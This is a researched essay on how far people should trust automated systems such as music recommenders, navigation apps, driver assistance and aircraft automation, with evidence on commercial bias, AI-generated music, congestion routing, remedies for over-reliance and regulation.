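An automated system can be good at its task and still serve the aims of someone other than its user. Similarly, a taxi driver who knows every street in a city can take a visitor the long way round to increase the fare. The driver's skill makes this easier to get away with, because the detour looks like local knowledge. Good performance is therefore weak evidence about purpose, which Lee and See treat as a separate ground for trust.

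The question hardly arises with an autopilot, because the pilot selects the heading, the instruments show whether the aircraft is holding it, and the manufacturer gains nothing if it flies a different one. A music service, however, has to satisfy artists and record labels as well as listeners, and it pays for the music it plays. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) proposes judging a music recommender partly by how many new listeners it introduces to each artist. A service that did well on this measure would sometimes introduce listeners to an unknown band by playing a song that suits them slightly less. They may enjoy the surprise, but helping a band find an audience is a different aim from playing the song a listener is most likely to enjoy.

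### How much do recommendations change what people hear?

Placement on a popular playlist can greatly increase a song's streams. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated that being on Today's Top Hits, a Spotify playlist with about 18 million followers at the time, gave a song almost 20 million extra streams, worth at least $116,000. Spotify's staff choose the songs on that list, so the estimate reflects the effect of prominent placement rather than of an algorithm.

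However, Paul Lamere, who worked for Spotify, found in 2014 that listeners skipped about a quarter of songs within five seconds and nearly half before the end. His figures cover all listening, including songs people picked themselves.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested in 2008 what happens when a music site misleads its users about which songs are popular. They set up an online market where 12,207 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. In some versions, they reversed the popularity chart, so the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular. People tried and downloaded the songs that seemed popular, so most songs moved towards their false positions. The very best songs recovered in the long run. Overall, people downloaded fewer songs than they did with an honest chart.

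Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that people were willing to pay more for songs that the researchers had randomly given high ratings. A listener's own judgement is therefore not a fully independent check on a recommendation.

### Do people prefer a human's taste?

Logg and colleagues found that people readily accept an algorithm's forecast of the music charts. People are more reluctant to let software choose what they will enjoy. In 2019 Michael Yeomans and colleagues compared people with a simple recommender at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The recommender did better than strangers, and even than friends and spouses. People still preferred recommendations from other people, partly because they found it harder to understand how the software chose.

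Chiara Longoni and Luca Cian reported a similar split in 2022. People favoured recommendations from AI when they cared about a product's practical qualities, and from humans when they cared about pleasure. If this holds for music, some listeners under-rely on automated recommendations, rejecting suggestions they would have liked. But research on jokes is limited evidence about music services, which often have years of data on a listener and make suggestions that are very easy to try.

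### Does Spotify narrow people's listening?

In 2020 Ashton Anderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at Spotify, measured how varied each user's listening was. They treated two songs as similar if the same people tended to play them. Listening that came from recommendations was less varied than listening people chose themselves, and users whose listening became more varied over time did so by relying less on recommendations. These findings don't show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste, because people may search for songs themselves when they want something different.

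A randomised Spotify experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. David Holtz and colleagues gave some users podcast recommendations based on their own listening and showed others podcasts that were popular with people like them. Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 29% but made each person's choices about 12% less varied. Across all users, variety rose by 6% because people's choices became less alike, with a cyclist hearing more about cycling and a history enthusiast more about history.

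Narrower listening isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who loves bluegrass may want nothing else. But Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users with more varied listening were more likely to stay with the service and to start paying for it. Spotify therefore has a commercial reason to keep listening varied, although a recommender that engineers tune to this week's plays and skips may still narrow it.

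### Promotion in exchange for lower royalties

Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels mark songs for the recommender to favour. They pay nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties that marked songs earn from plays in the parts of the service where Discovery Mode operates.

For every $100 in royalties that a song used to earn there, the artist now gets $70, so the song needs about 43% more plays to break even. An artist who gets 60% more plays earns $112. But recommended listening is limited, and one song's extra plays mostly replace plays of other songs. If every artist joined and total listening stayed the same, no artist would gain an advantage, and Spotify would keep 30% of the royalties they used to earn from those plays.

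In November 2025, Spotify subscriber Genevieve Capolongo sued the company in New York. Her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), describes Discovery Mode as a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play a record. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream and had subscribed for playlists that Spotify advertised as "made just for you", but kept getting Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices* reports that she sought more than $5 million on behalf of a class of users.

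Spotify replied that the lawsuit gets basic facts wrong. In a statement quoted by Rolling Stone India, the company said that artists can mark songs for consideration only in Radio, Autoplay and certain Mixes. Spotify also said that Discovery Mode "doesn't buy plays", does not affect the playlists Spotify's editors compile, and is clearly disclosed in the app and on its website.

Capolongo's experience is weak evidence of payola. Collaborative filtering tends to favour songs that many people play, so Drake would appear often even without a discount. But Spotify's distinction between buying plays and buying consideration matters little to a listener, since the point of consideration is to get more plays. Listeners also can't tell from a general notice about the programme whether the current song is one of the marked ones.

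No court has decided who is right. In *Capolongo v Spotify Memorandum Opinion and Order*, issued on 30 April, federal judge Koeltl (2026) sent the dispute to private arbitration because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use, and dismissed the claims she had made for other users. A rumour then spread online that subscribers could collect $500 each. Levine (2026), in *Spotify Payola Class Action*, explains that $500 was only the amount a person could request under a New York law, and that the ruling did not decide whether Spotify had deceived anyone.

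The ruling also shows why such claims are seldom tested. Capolongo estimated her loss at $5 to $21, but starting arbitration would cost her $215. Koeltl noted that the arbitrator could make the loser pay and that the Supreme Court allows companies to rule out class actions. Even so, few people would pursue $21 alone, and arbitration usually gives the public less evidence than a trial. The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow looked for users with individual claims (*Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?*, 2026) but later stopped accepting new clients.

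In April 2026 the attorney general of Texas demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music for an investigation. FOX 4 reports that the investigation concerns undisclosed deals to improve a song's position in playlists or recommendations. It could reveal such deals, but the demand for information doesn't establish that any of the five companies made them.

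### Why a bad song is obvious and a biased ranking is not

A music service can favour some songs for commercial reasons without playing bad ones that listeners would skip. Suppose a recommender gives one song a score of 0.75 for a listener and another 0.72. If the second song gets a 5% boost because its label accepted a lower royalty, its score rises to 0.756 and it plays first. The listener probably likes it and has no reason to suspect that it was boosted.

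Suppose the boosts reduce the share of recommended songs a listener likes from 75% to 72%. Someone who hears 30 recommendations a day would get about one more song they don't like each day, which could easily be bad luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the listener would need to rate about 3,400 songs from each version of the recommender. At 30 songs a day, that would take more than seven months, and the service doesn't offer an unboosted version for comparison. The company could run the same test on its users in minutes.

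The harm to each listener in this example is tiny, but a musician whose songs are never boosted may be harmed more. The musician can't detect the harm either, because a song could go unheard due to bad luck, unpopularity or a disadvantage in the ranking.

### AI-generated songs

In 2025 the Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs and publicity photographs were AI-generated, gained millions of streams on Spotify within weeks. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that the songs also appeared in some users' Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist of new suggestions. The recommender may have predicted those users' taste quite well, but many of them would have wanted to know that the band didn't exist.

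The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI-generated music. About 10% of the tracks it received each day in January 2025 were AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By April 2026 the share was about 44%. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the share passed half on peak days in June, with about 90,000 AI-generated tracks arriving each day.

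AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams overall. Fraudsters upload tracks and use bots to play them, because many services divide a pool of money according to each artist's share of streams. If the same rate of fraud applied in 2026, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

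Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) presents the low figures alongside evidence that listeners like AI music less and less. Deezer's alternative explanation is that few people come across AI-generated songs because it removes them from its recommendations and editors' playlists. Its data can't separate the two explanations or show how often AI-generated songs are recommended on services that don't remove them.

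Listeners can't easily detect AI-generated songs. Deezer commissioned a survey in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI-generated songs and one by humans, and 97% failed to tell them apart. If people had to classify each song separately, random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so a 3% success rate is worse than chance. Perhaps most people assume a song is by humans unless something sounds wrong. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), a randomised experiment, found that people identify the AI-generated song in a pair more reliably when the two songs are similar, but streaming services don't give listeners such pairs to compare.

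People's beliefs about a song can also affect how much they like it. In 2023 Daniel Shank and colleagues found that people liked classical excerpts less when told that an AI had composed them, though the same information made no difference for electronic music. In Deezer's survey, 73% of streaming users wanted to know if a service was recommending fully AI-generated music. When a listener enjoys such a song without knowing its origin, the service has predicted their taste correctly but still served them poorly by not telling them.

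Deezer and Spotify now deal with the problem in different ways. Deezer's detector looks for traces that music-generating models leave in the audio. The company says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 tracks of each kind arriving daily, it would miss about 180 AI-generated tracks each day and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones, whose makers would lose their place in recommendations.

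The real number of misses may be higher. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, achieved 99.8% accuracy with an early detector at Deezer but warned that such a score is "not the end of the story". A detector can fail when someone alters the audio or generates it with a model that wasn't in the detector's training data, and fraudsters have good reason to try both. Deezer says its newer system is better at detecting music from such models.

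Spotify's policy concerns the artist's identity instead. In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles that appear to present an AI-generated person as real, and said it would leave these profiles out of recommendations unless a listener chooses otherwise, for example by following one. Artists can disclose this themselves, and Spotify's staff also review profiles, starting with those with larger audiences. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, notes that much of the music on such profiles is probably AI-generated too. But a real person who uploads fully AI-generated songs under their own name doesn't need the badge, because Spotify leaves it to artists to disclose how they made the music.

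Both companies' policies are some evidence that they care about what listeners want, but their financial interests are mixed. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that AI-generated music could save a service money on licences in the short term but damage its reputation and reduce subscriptions in the long term. A company has more reason to protect its subscribers if it expects to keep them for years than if it needs to cut costs this quarter.

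### When the fastest route slows everyone down

Navigation apps mostly try to save their users time, and they seem to succeed. In a 2021 study of Salt Lake City, Google used a traffic simulation to estimate that people who followed Google Maps cut their travel time by 6.5% on average, or about 80 seconds on a 20-minute trip. Those who were sent on a different route from their usual one saved 12.5%. The figures are Google's own and come from the pandemic, when traffic was lighter.

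But a route that is best for one driver can be bad for drivers as a group. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920. Suppose 100 drivers can choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow one takes 0.6 minutes for every driver on it, so it takes 60 minutes if all 100 use it and less otherwise. The narrow road is never slower, so an app that offers each driver the fastest route can send all 100 of them there.

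| Drivers on the narrow road | Time on the narrow road | Average for all 100 drivers | Time a driver on the wide road would save by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 min | 60 min | Nobody is on it |
| 98 | 58.8 min | 58.8 min | 0.6 min |
| 80 | 48 min | 50.4 min | 11.4 min |
| 50 | 30 min | 45 min | 29.4 min |

An even split gives the lowest average, 45 minutes. The 50 drivers on the wide road still need 60 minutes, the same as when everyone took the narrow road. Any one of them could save almost half an hour by switching, but that would delay each of the 50 drivers already on the narrow road by 0.6 minutes, or 30 minutes in total, slightly more than the switching driver would gain.

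An app could split drivers evenly only by giving half of them a route that takes twice as long as the other. If it told them this was the fastest route, it would be lying. It could let drivers take turns, so that each averaged 45 minutes over many trips, but a driver late for work would be tempted to ignore the app.

The first few diversions are much easier to justify. Moving two drivers to the wide road saves each of the other 98 more than a minute, and each of the two would save only 36 seconds by switching back. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, a 2016 study of real cities by Çolak, Lima and González, likewise found that routing with a moderate regard for the common good would be enough to save significant travel time.

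### Google's routing experiment

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month test of small diversions on real traffic in ten large US cities. Google's researchers chose about 100 often congested stretches of road in each city. On some days, Google Maps worked as usual. On others, it added a penalty to these stretches, so it favoured alternatives with similar travel times. This changed the recommended route on fewer than 2% of observed trips.

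Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches, and fuel consumption fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. Comparing the same cities on different days is a strong design because permanent differences between cities can't distort the result. The comparison can't show whether faster roads would eventually attract more drivers and fill up again.

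A 0.35% rise in speed saves about 4 seconds on a 20-minute trip, which no driver would notice. But if a city has a million such trips a day, the total saved is nearly 1,200 hours. If Google diverted 2% of those trips, each diverted trip could take three and a half minutes longer before the losses cancelled the gains. Arora and Kreidieh say the alternative routes took a similar time, but they don't report how many minutes, if any, the diverted drivers lost. People who don't use Google Maps also benefited, since they drive on the same roads.

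The main objection is that Google did this without asking drivers. Arora and Kreidieh don't mention seeking drivers' consent or telling them that the app had changed how it chose routes. Drivers reasonably assume that a navigation app picks the best route for them, but on some trips Google's app also took other people's journeys into account. Residents of the roads that received the extra traffic had no say either.

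Google could reply that companies constantly test software changes, that every routing method affects other people, and that the usual one sends drivers into jams without their consent. These are fair points for an experiment that inconvenienced each driver so little. They would be much weaker for a permanent system that diverted more traffic, because the sacrifice grows with the number of diverted drivers, as the two-road example shows. Google could also tell users which routes are meant to reduce congestion and let them turn off the preference for those routes. Google Maps already does this for fuel-efficient routes, which it marks with a leaf.

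### Traffic on residential streets

Some of the people most affected by navigation apps aren't using them. In 2017, the apps sent so many drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. These residents had never chosen to trust the apps, and better judgement by the apps' users wouldn't have cleared their streets.

*Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 90 similar incidents from a news database, all reported between 2010 and 2023. In 59 of the reports, the complaint was that apps had moved traffic from main roads onto other streets.

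| Problem | Reports, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Congestion | 34 |
| Heavy lorries on unsuitable roads | 21 |
| Drivers breaking traffic laws | 16 |
| Worries about safety | 14 |
| Daily inconvenience for residents | 13 |
| Damage to roads or property | 11 |
| Accidents | 9 |
| Noise and air pollution | 8 |

Many reports mention several problems, so the numbers add up to more than 90. They show what people complain about but don't measure how common each problem is. Fifty of the reports came from Britain and 29 from the United States, partly because the researchers searched in English. Residents and journalists may also blame an app for traffic that would have come anyway. Drivers near a jammed motorway looked for shortcuts before they had smartphones, but the apps show the same shortcut to thousands of strangers at once.

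Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*. They simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and varied the share of drivers who followed a navigation app. When every driver followed the app, traffic covered up to 14% fewer stretches of road than when none did, and a larger share of emissions came from highways and other major roads. In Florence, that share rose from 18% to 36%.

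The two findings are compatible, because a small part of a motorway's traffic can overwhelm a small street. If 5% of the 6,000 cars an hour on a motorway turn off into a street that normally carries 30 an hour, the street carries eleven times its usual traffic, while the motorway still has 95% of its cars.

In the simulations, the apps usually reduced total emissions when few drivers used them. In heavy traffic, wider use shrank the benefit in some cases and raised emissions in others. In Rome, emissions ended up 2% higher with Google Maps and 9% higher with Bing Maps than with no app, but in Milan Google Maps reduced them even when everyone used it. Cornacchia and colleagues probably overstate the harm, because their simulated apps planned routes from typical traffic and couldn't react to the jams they were causing. Real apps can react, but only after a jam has begun to form.

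Towns have closed streets, banned turns and lowered speed limits to keep the traffic out. Schade and colleagues found that most local government measures worked, while residents' own attempts were much less successful. But a measure that works for one street may move the cars to the next, Savino says in *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the SNSF, the Swiss research funder that supported the study.

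The researchers would rather have apps show the effects of each route and let drivers choose. Schade gives the example of a lorry driver who could speed through a quiet residential area or spend ten more minutes in a jam. Some drivers would wait, but those on a delivery schedule have a strong reason not to. If the lorry delays 40 residents by 30 seconds each, they lose 20 minutes in total so that the driver can save 10, and the driver may never learn that they were there.

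## What brings people's trust closer to what a system can do?

Most attempts to correct people's trust, like Schade and colleagues' proposal for navigation apps, rely on users to act sensibly once they know enough. Other remedies keep users involved in the task, change the machine so that it needs less watching, or impose duties on the companies that build and operate it.

### Telling people more about the system

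A pilot who knows that an automated adviser is right 90% of the time still doesn't know which pieces of advice to doubt. A confidence display addresses this by showing the system's estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested one with 30 pilots, who flew through simulated icing with an automated adviser. Pilots who saw the adviser's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

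Such a display helps only if the system shows lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. It would not have helped at the collapsed bridge in Hickory, because an app whose map still includes the bridge would show high confidence in the route across it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in all, in which explanations of a system's answers reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A driver can check "Unpaved for the next 12 miles" against the view through the windscreen, but "Fastest route" gives the driver nothing to check. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers.

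*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a study from the University of Western Australia, tested transparency, which means showing users what the automation is doing and why. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. With a more transparent display, they judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and felt less burdened. Whenever their trust was inappropriate, some participants also received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback, which apparently did not specify what to look for, did not make their decisions more accurate with either display.

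The US Army's aeromedical laboratory found that transparency can do harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators do four simulated tasks at once, with automation that responded to their estimated workload. The display showed the automation's state and reasoning in some sessions and hid them in others. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose to hand over a task or the automation took it over on its own. Every aviator tried all four combinations.

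The transparent display increased workload and left the aviators worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. The two studies may have had different results because the Army's aviators had less attention to spare. They had to read the extra information on top of four other tasks, while in the Australian study judging the advice was the task itself. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the extra information by default in busy phases of flight and offering it in training or on request.

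The aviators also understood the situation better when they chose the handovers themselves. Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handovers improve trust calibration too, but their evidence is thin. The aviators' use of the automation and their answers to a trust questionnaire did not change significantly. The only individual measure of trust that changed significantly was the time they spent looking at one automated task, which fell. The researchers interpret this as well-placed trust, but it could equally be complacency. The aviators' better understanding is some evidence against complacency, but the study did not compare how much they monitored the automation with how much monitoring it needed.

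Companies can also tell people about a system's limits before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people chosen to represent the UK population. Each person rated 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Before that, one group saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or both. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

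Compared with seeing no examples, learning about this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect on people's ratings of individual predictions and no clear effect on their overall trust in the system. What people learned beforehand explained about 3% of the variation in how closely their ratings of the predictions matched the AI's performance, while the set of 15 cases they happened to see explained more than 30%.

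Ventura and colleagues take this to mean that experience with a system matters more than information about it. But the second figure would be large even if nobody had learned anything from the cases. People's trust ratings averaged 70 out of 100. If everyone always answered 70, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained 50% would look too trusting. Which set people saw explained only about 6% of the variation in their ratings. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not find out which predictions were right.

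### Why general warnings are weak

A warning that a system "may make mistakes" lowers trust in its right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 cases right, and a user working alone would get 80% right, both among those 95 and among the other 5.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user accepts everything | 0 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95 |
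| A general warning makes the user reject one answer in five at random | 19 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 92 |
| A specific cue makes the user reject 10 doubtful answers | 6 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 97 |

The general warning reduces the over-reliance rate from 100% to 80%, but the user makes more mistakes than before. The cue improves the user's decisions by helping them tell good answers from bad, which Lee and See call resolution.

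People may also hear a warning and go on as before, as many of Parasuraman and colleagues' participants did after learning that the computer was imperfect.

Seeing a system fail affects people's trust more than being told that it might. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated plant with an automated aid. Half had only been told that the aid could be wrong, while the other half had seen it make mistakes in training. The second group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not thoroughly enough. Trainers need to time such failures carefully, because trainees who see too many early on may stop using a good aid.

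### Keeping people involved

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions on 199 people. One made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and the third made them ask for it. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

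Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

A navigation app could ask drivers to confirm unusual routes, since they can't commit to a decision before every turn. The skiers who ended up in Plagne instead of La Plagne might have noticed the mistake if their device had asked them to confirm such a distant destination. If a prompt takes ten seconds, showing it on 1,000 trips adds almost three hours in total, but showing it only on the six routes that use a rough track adds one minute. People are also less likely to start dismissing a prompt without reading it if it appears rarely.

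Brief periods of manual work can help people notice when automation fails. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people do two tasks while a computer handled a third, monitoring a simulated aircraft's engines. During the first 40 minutes, participants missed most of the computer's failures. Some then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. After handing it back to the computer, they caught significantly more failures than people for whom the task had stayed automated throughout. Flying by hand may therefore make pilots better supervisors of automation as well as keep up their skills. However, people lose the automation's advantages while they work manually.

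Car manufacturers try to keep drivers involved by monitoring them. Drivers can pass a check that measures force on the steering wheel by nudging it, as those who borrowed a Tesla from IIHS soon learned. A camera that follows the driver's head and eyes is harder to get around. In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems, including how well they monitored drivers' eyes and hands, and found 11 poor, one acceptable and none good.

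Even good monitoring takes time to detect a lapse. The EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since July 2024, and at higher speeds the car must warn a driver who has looked away for 3.5 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 110 metres in that time. If a driver looks down just as a stopped lorry comes into view five seconds ahead, the warning comes with a second and a half left, about the time it takes to react. Cameras can therefore end long lapses but can't prevent a crash caused by a short lapse at the wrong moment.

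A camera also cannot tell whether a driver who is looking at the road has understood that they need to act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-steering car on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car headed for an obstacle (a stationary car or a bag) and did not avoid it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. The drivers who crashed seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, as it had dealt with everything else.

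### Designs that need less watching

If people can't watch a system reliably, manufacturers can prevent them from using it where it needs watching most. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict automated driving systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors, for example, allows Super Cruise to run only on roads that the company has mapped. Such restrictions work well for fixed limits such as road type, but they are harder to apply in fog because the car first has to detect that its cameras can't see. Tesla's system failed to do this in some of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

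Blocking also creates more handovers. If a system switches itself off at the edge of its permitted area, a driver who doesn't notice may let the car drift out of its lane, as happened when Tesla drivers switched off the automatic steering by accident. If the driver doesn't take over, it is usually safest for the car to stop by itself, preferably off the road, because a car stopped in a motorway lane obstructs the traffic behind it. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its nearest equivalent is an automatic landing system like Garmin's Autoland, which has a much harder job than a car that pulls over.

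Designers can also make mistakes easy to reverse. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines at home and records when people take them. One asked for confirmation before recording anything, another recorded automatically but offered an undo button, and the third was fully automatic. The 53 participants found the fully automatic version less disruptive but trusted it less and were less satisfied with it. The study measured opinions, so it can't show whether an undo button leads people to catch more errors.

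In their paper, You and Zhou suggest automating routine, low-risk actions, adding an undo option where mistakes would have serious consequences, and requiring confirmation for actions that are both unusual and risky. Music services already let listeners undo a bad choice in a second by skipping the song. A driver can undo a wrong turn until the road becomes too narrow to turn round. Correcting a wrong altitude depends on someone noticing it in time.

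For navigation apps, correcting the map is usually better than making drivers more careful. Suppose 200 drivers who don't know the area would follow an app to a collapsed bridge at night each year, and half would see the gap in time. If a training campaign raised that share to three-quarters, 50 people would still drive off the edge. The campaign would also have to reach every driver who might pass that way, while one correction to the map would protect all 200. The US Department of Transportation supports a common data format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, that road authorities can use to send roadwork details to app companies. The format would help with closed public streets but probably not with a private road like the one in Hickory.

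### Names and advertising

A product's name is often the first thing people learn about what it can do. In 2019 IIHS published a survey of about 2,000 drivers who were told the names of five driver-assistance systems but not their makers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Some respondents would have recognised Tesla's product and may have been judging its reputation. The survey measured beliefs, so it can't show how many drivers let go of the wheel because of a name.

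The name "Autopilot" can mislead car buyers, most of whom have never had to supervise an aircraft's autopilot and may know it only as the thing that flies the plane. Tesla could argue that the name is accurate, since an aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision. California has banned carmakers from marketing driver assistance in a way that makes it sound autonomous, and in December 2025 the state's motor-vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading. A better name costs almost nothing and has few side effects, though it can do little for owners who have already formed habits.

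### What the rules require

Regulators have adopted several of these remedies, but little of what they have written is binding yet.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance on managing the flight path | No | Active since November 2022 |
| EASA's general standards for AI in aviation | Not yet | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, human oversight of listed high-risk uses | Yes, once it applies | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
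| EU AI Act, human oversight of AI in certain regulated products | Yes, once it applies | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, changes to aviation law | Yes, for those who write aviation rules | In force since 27 July 2026 |

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights, including a whole departure or arrival at least periodically. It recommends that the captain decide when, considering weather, traffic and fatigue. The agency warns that airlines may erode their pilots' skills by requiring too much use of automation, a warning that fits Asiana's policy before the San Francisco crash. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Researchers have shown that pilots who have practiced recently tend to fly better, but they haven't established how much practice is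 enough.

The guidance also recommends that airlines surprise their pilots in the simulator, because pilots know the standard exercises too well for those to show their real skill. In one suggested exercise, a pilot flies a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic throttle or help from a controller. Separate, binding US rules require airline pilots to practise recovering from a stall and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, both of which the crew of Air France 447 needed to do.

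EASA's proposal covers how to show that an AI system is safe, how people work with it and the ethics of using it. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reports that a second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust AI systems too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's planned role is realistic when something goes wrong.

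The AI Act may be the first major law to mention automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much. These overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it in a safe state.

The article will have less direct effect than this suggests on the systems that travellers and listeners use. A conventional autopilot probably isn't AI under the Act. For AI safety components in aircraft, *Article 108* requires aviation rule-makers to take the Act's requirements into account, and a similar provision covers cars. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that software intended only for assistance or convenience does not have a safety function. Navigation apps therefore seem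 likely to escape the high-risk rules, even though a bad route can kill. Because the maker determines a system's intended purpose, the same software could be treated differently depending on whether the maker says it prevents harm or saves effort.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on the companies that supply AI systems does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. The law does require interfaces that let people oversee the system effectively, but its weakest part is the reliance on people being aware of the bias. The drivers in Victor's study had heard about their car's limits, and more than a quarter still crashed. A court would also find it hard to determine whether someone had been sufficiently aware of their own bias.

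### Should safety depend on the user's trust?

Those who favour training think that people will always have to deal with failures that designers did not foresee. Under FAA guidance, pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times and should be able to fly an entire flight by hand. They can use that skill in many kinds of failure, including unforeseen ones. Keeping pilots responsible also makes it harder for a crew to assume that the computer is handling the flight.

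Others, like Bainbridge and Sharpe, doubt that people can stay vigilant when a system hardly ever fails. On this view, asking users to match their trust to what a system can do makes them responsible for a problem that only the maker can fix. The argument is strongest for cars, because millions of drivers will never train in a simulator. The evidence of benefit is also much stronger for automatic emergency braking, which needs no supervision, than for driver assistance, which the driver must supervise.

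A common objection to making a system safer is that people will then pay less attention to it. This can cause a small improvement to increase accidents, but not a large enough one. Suppose a system fails dangerously 100 times a year and its users catch 80 of the failures, leaving 20 accidents. Training that halves the number they miss leaves 10. If the maker instead cuts the failures to 10, there are 2 accidents if users stay as watchful, and at most 10 even if they stop watching. But if the maker only cuts the failures to 50 and users then catch just half of them, accidents rise to 25.

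Not relying on users' judgement also means trusting the designers more, and Boeing's original design of MCAS did not deserve that trust. Better design would have prevented the two 737 MAX crashes, but better information for the pilots might have too, so the crashes don't settle which approach is better.

How much time people have to react and how safely the vehicle can stop matter more than any general preference for design or training. A motorist with five seconds to react needs a car that can brake or stop by itself. An airline crew often has minutes to react but can't stop in flight, so training pilots remains worthwhile even in a very well designed aircraft.

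EASA thinks an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people will rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. This puts more of the burden on the maker as people check less, but it works only if the checks are truly independent. The hourly position plots on the *Royal Majesty* would have looked like verification in an audit, but they relied on the same receiver that needed checking.
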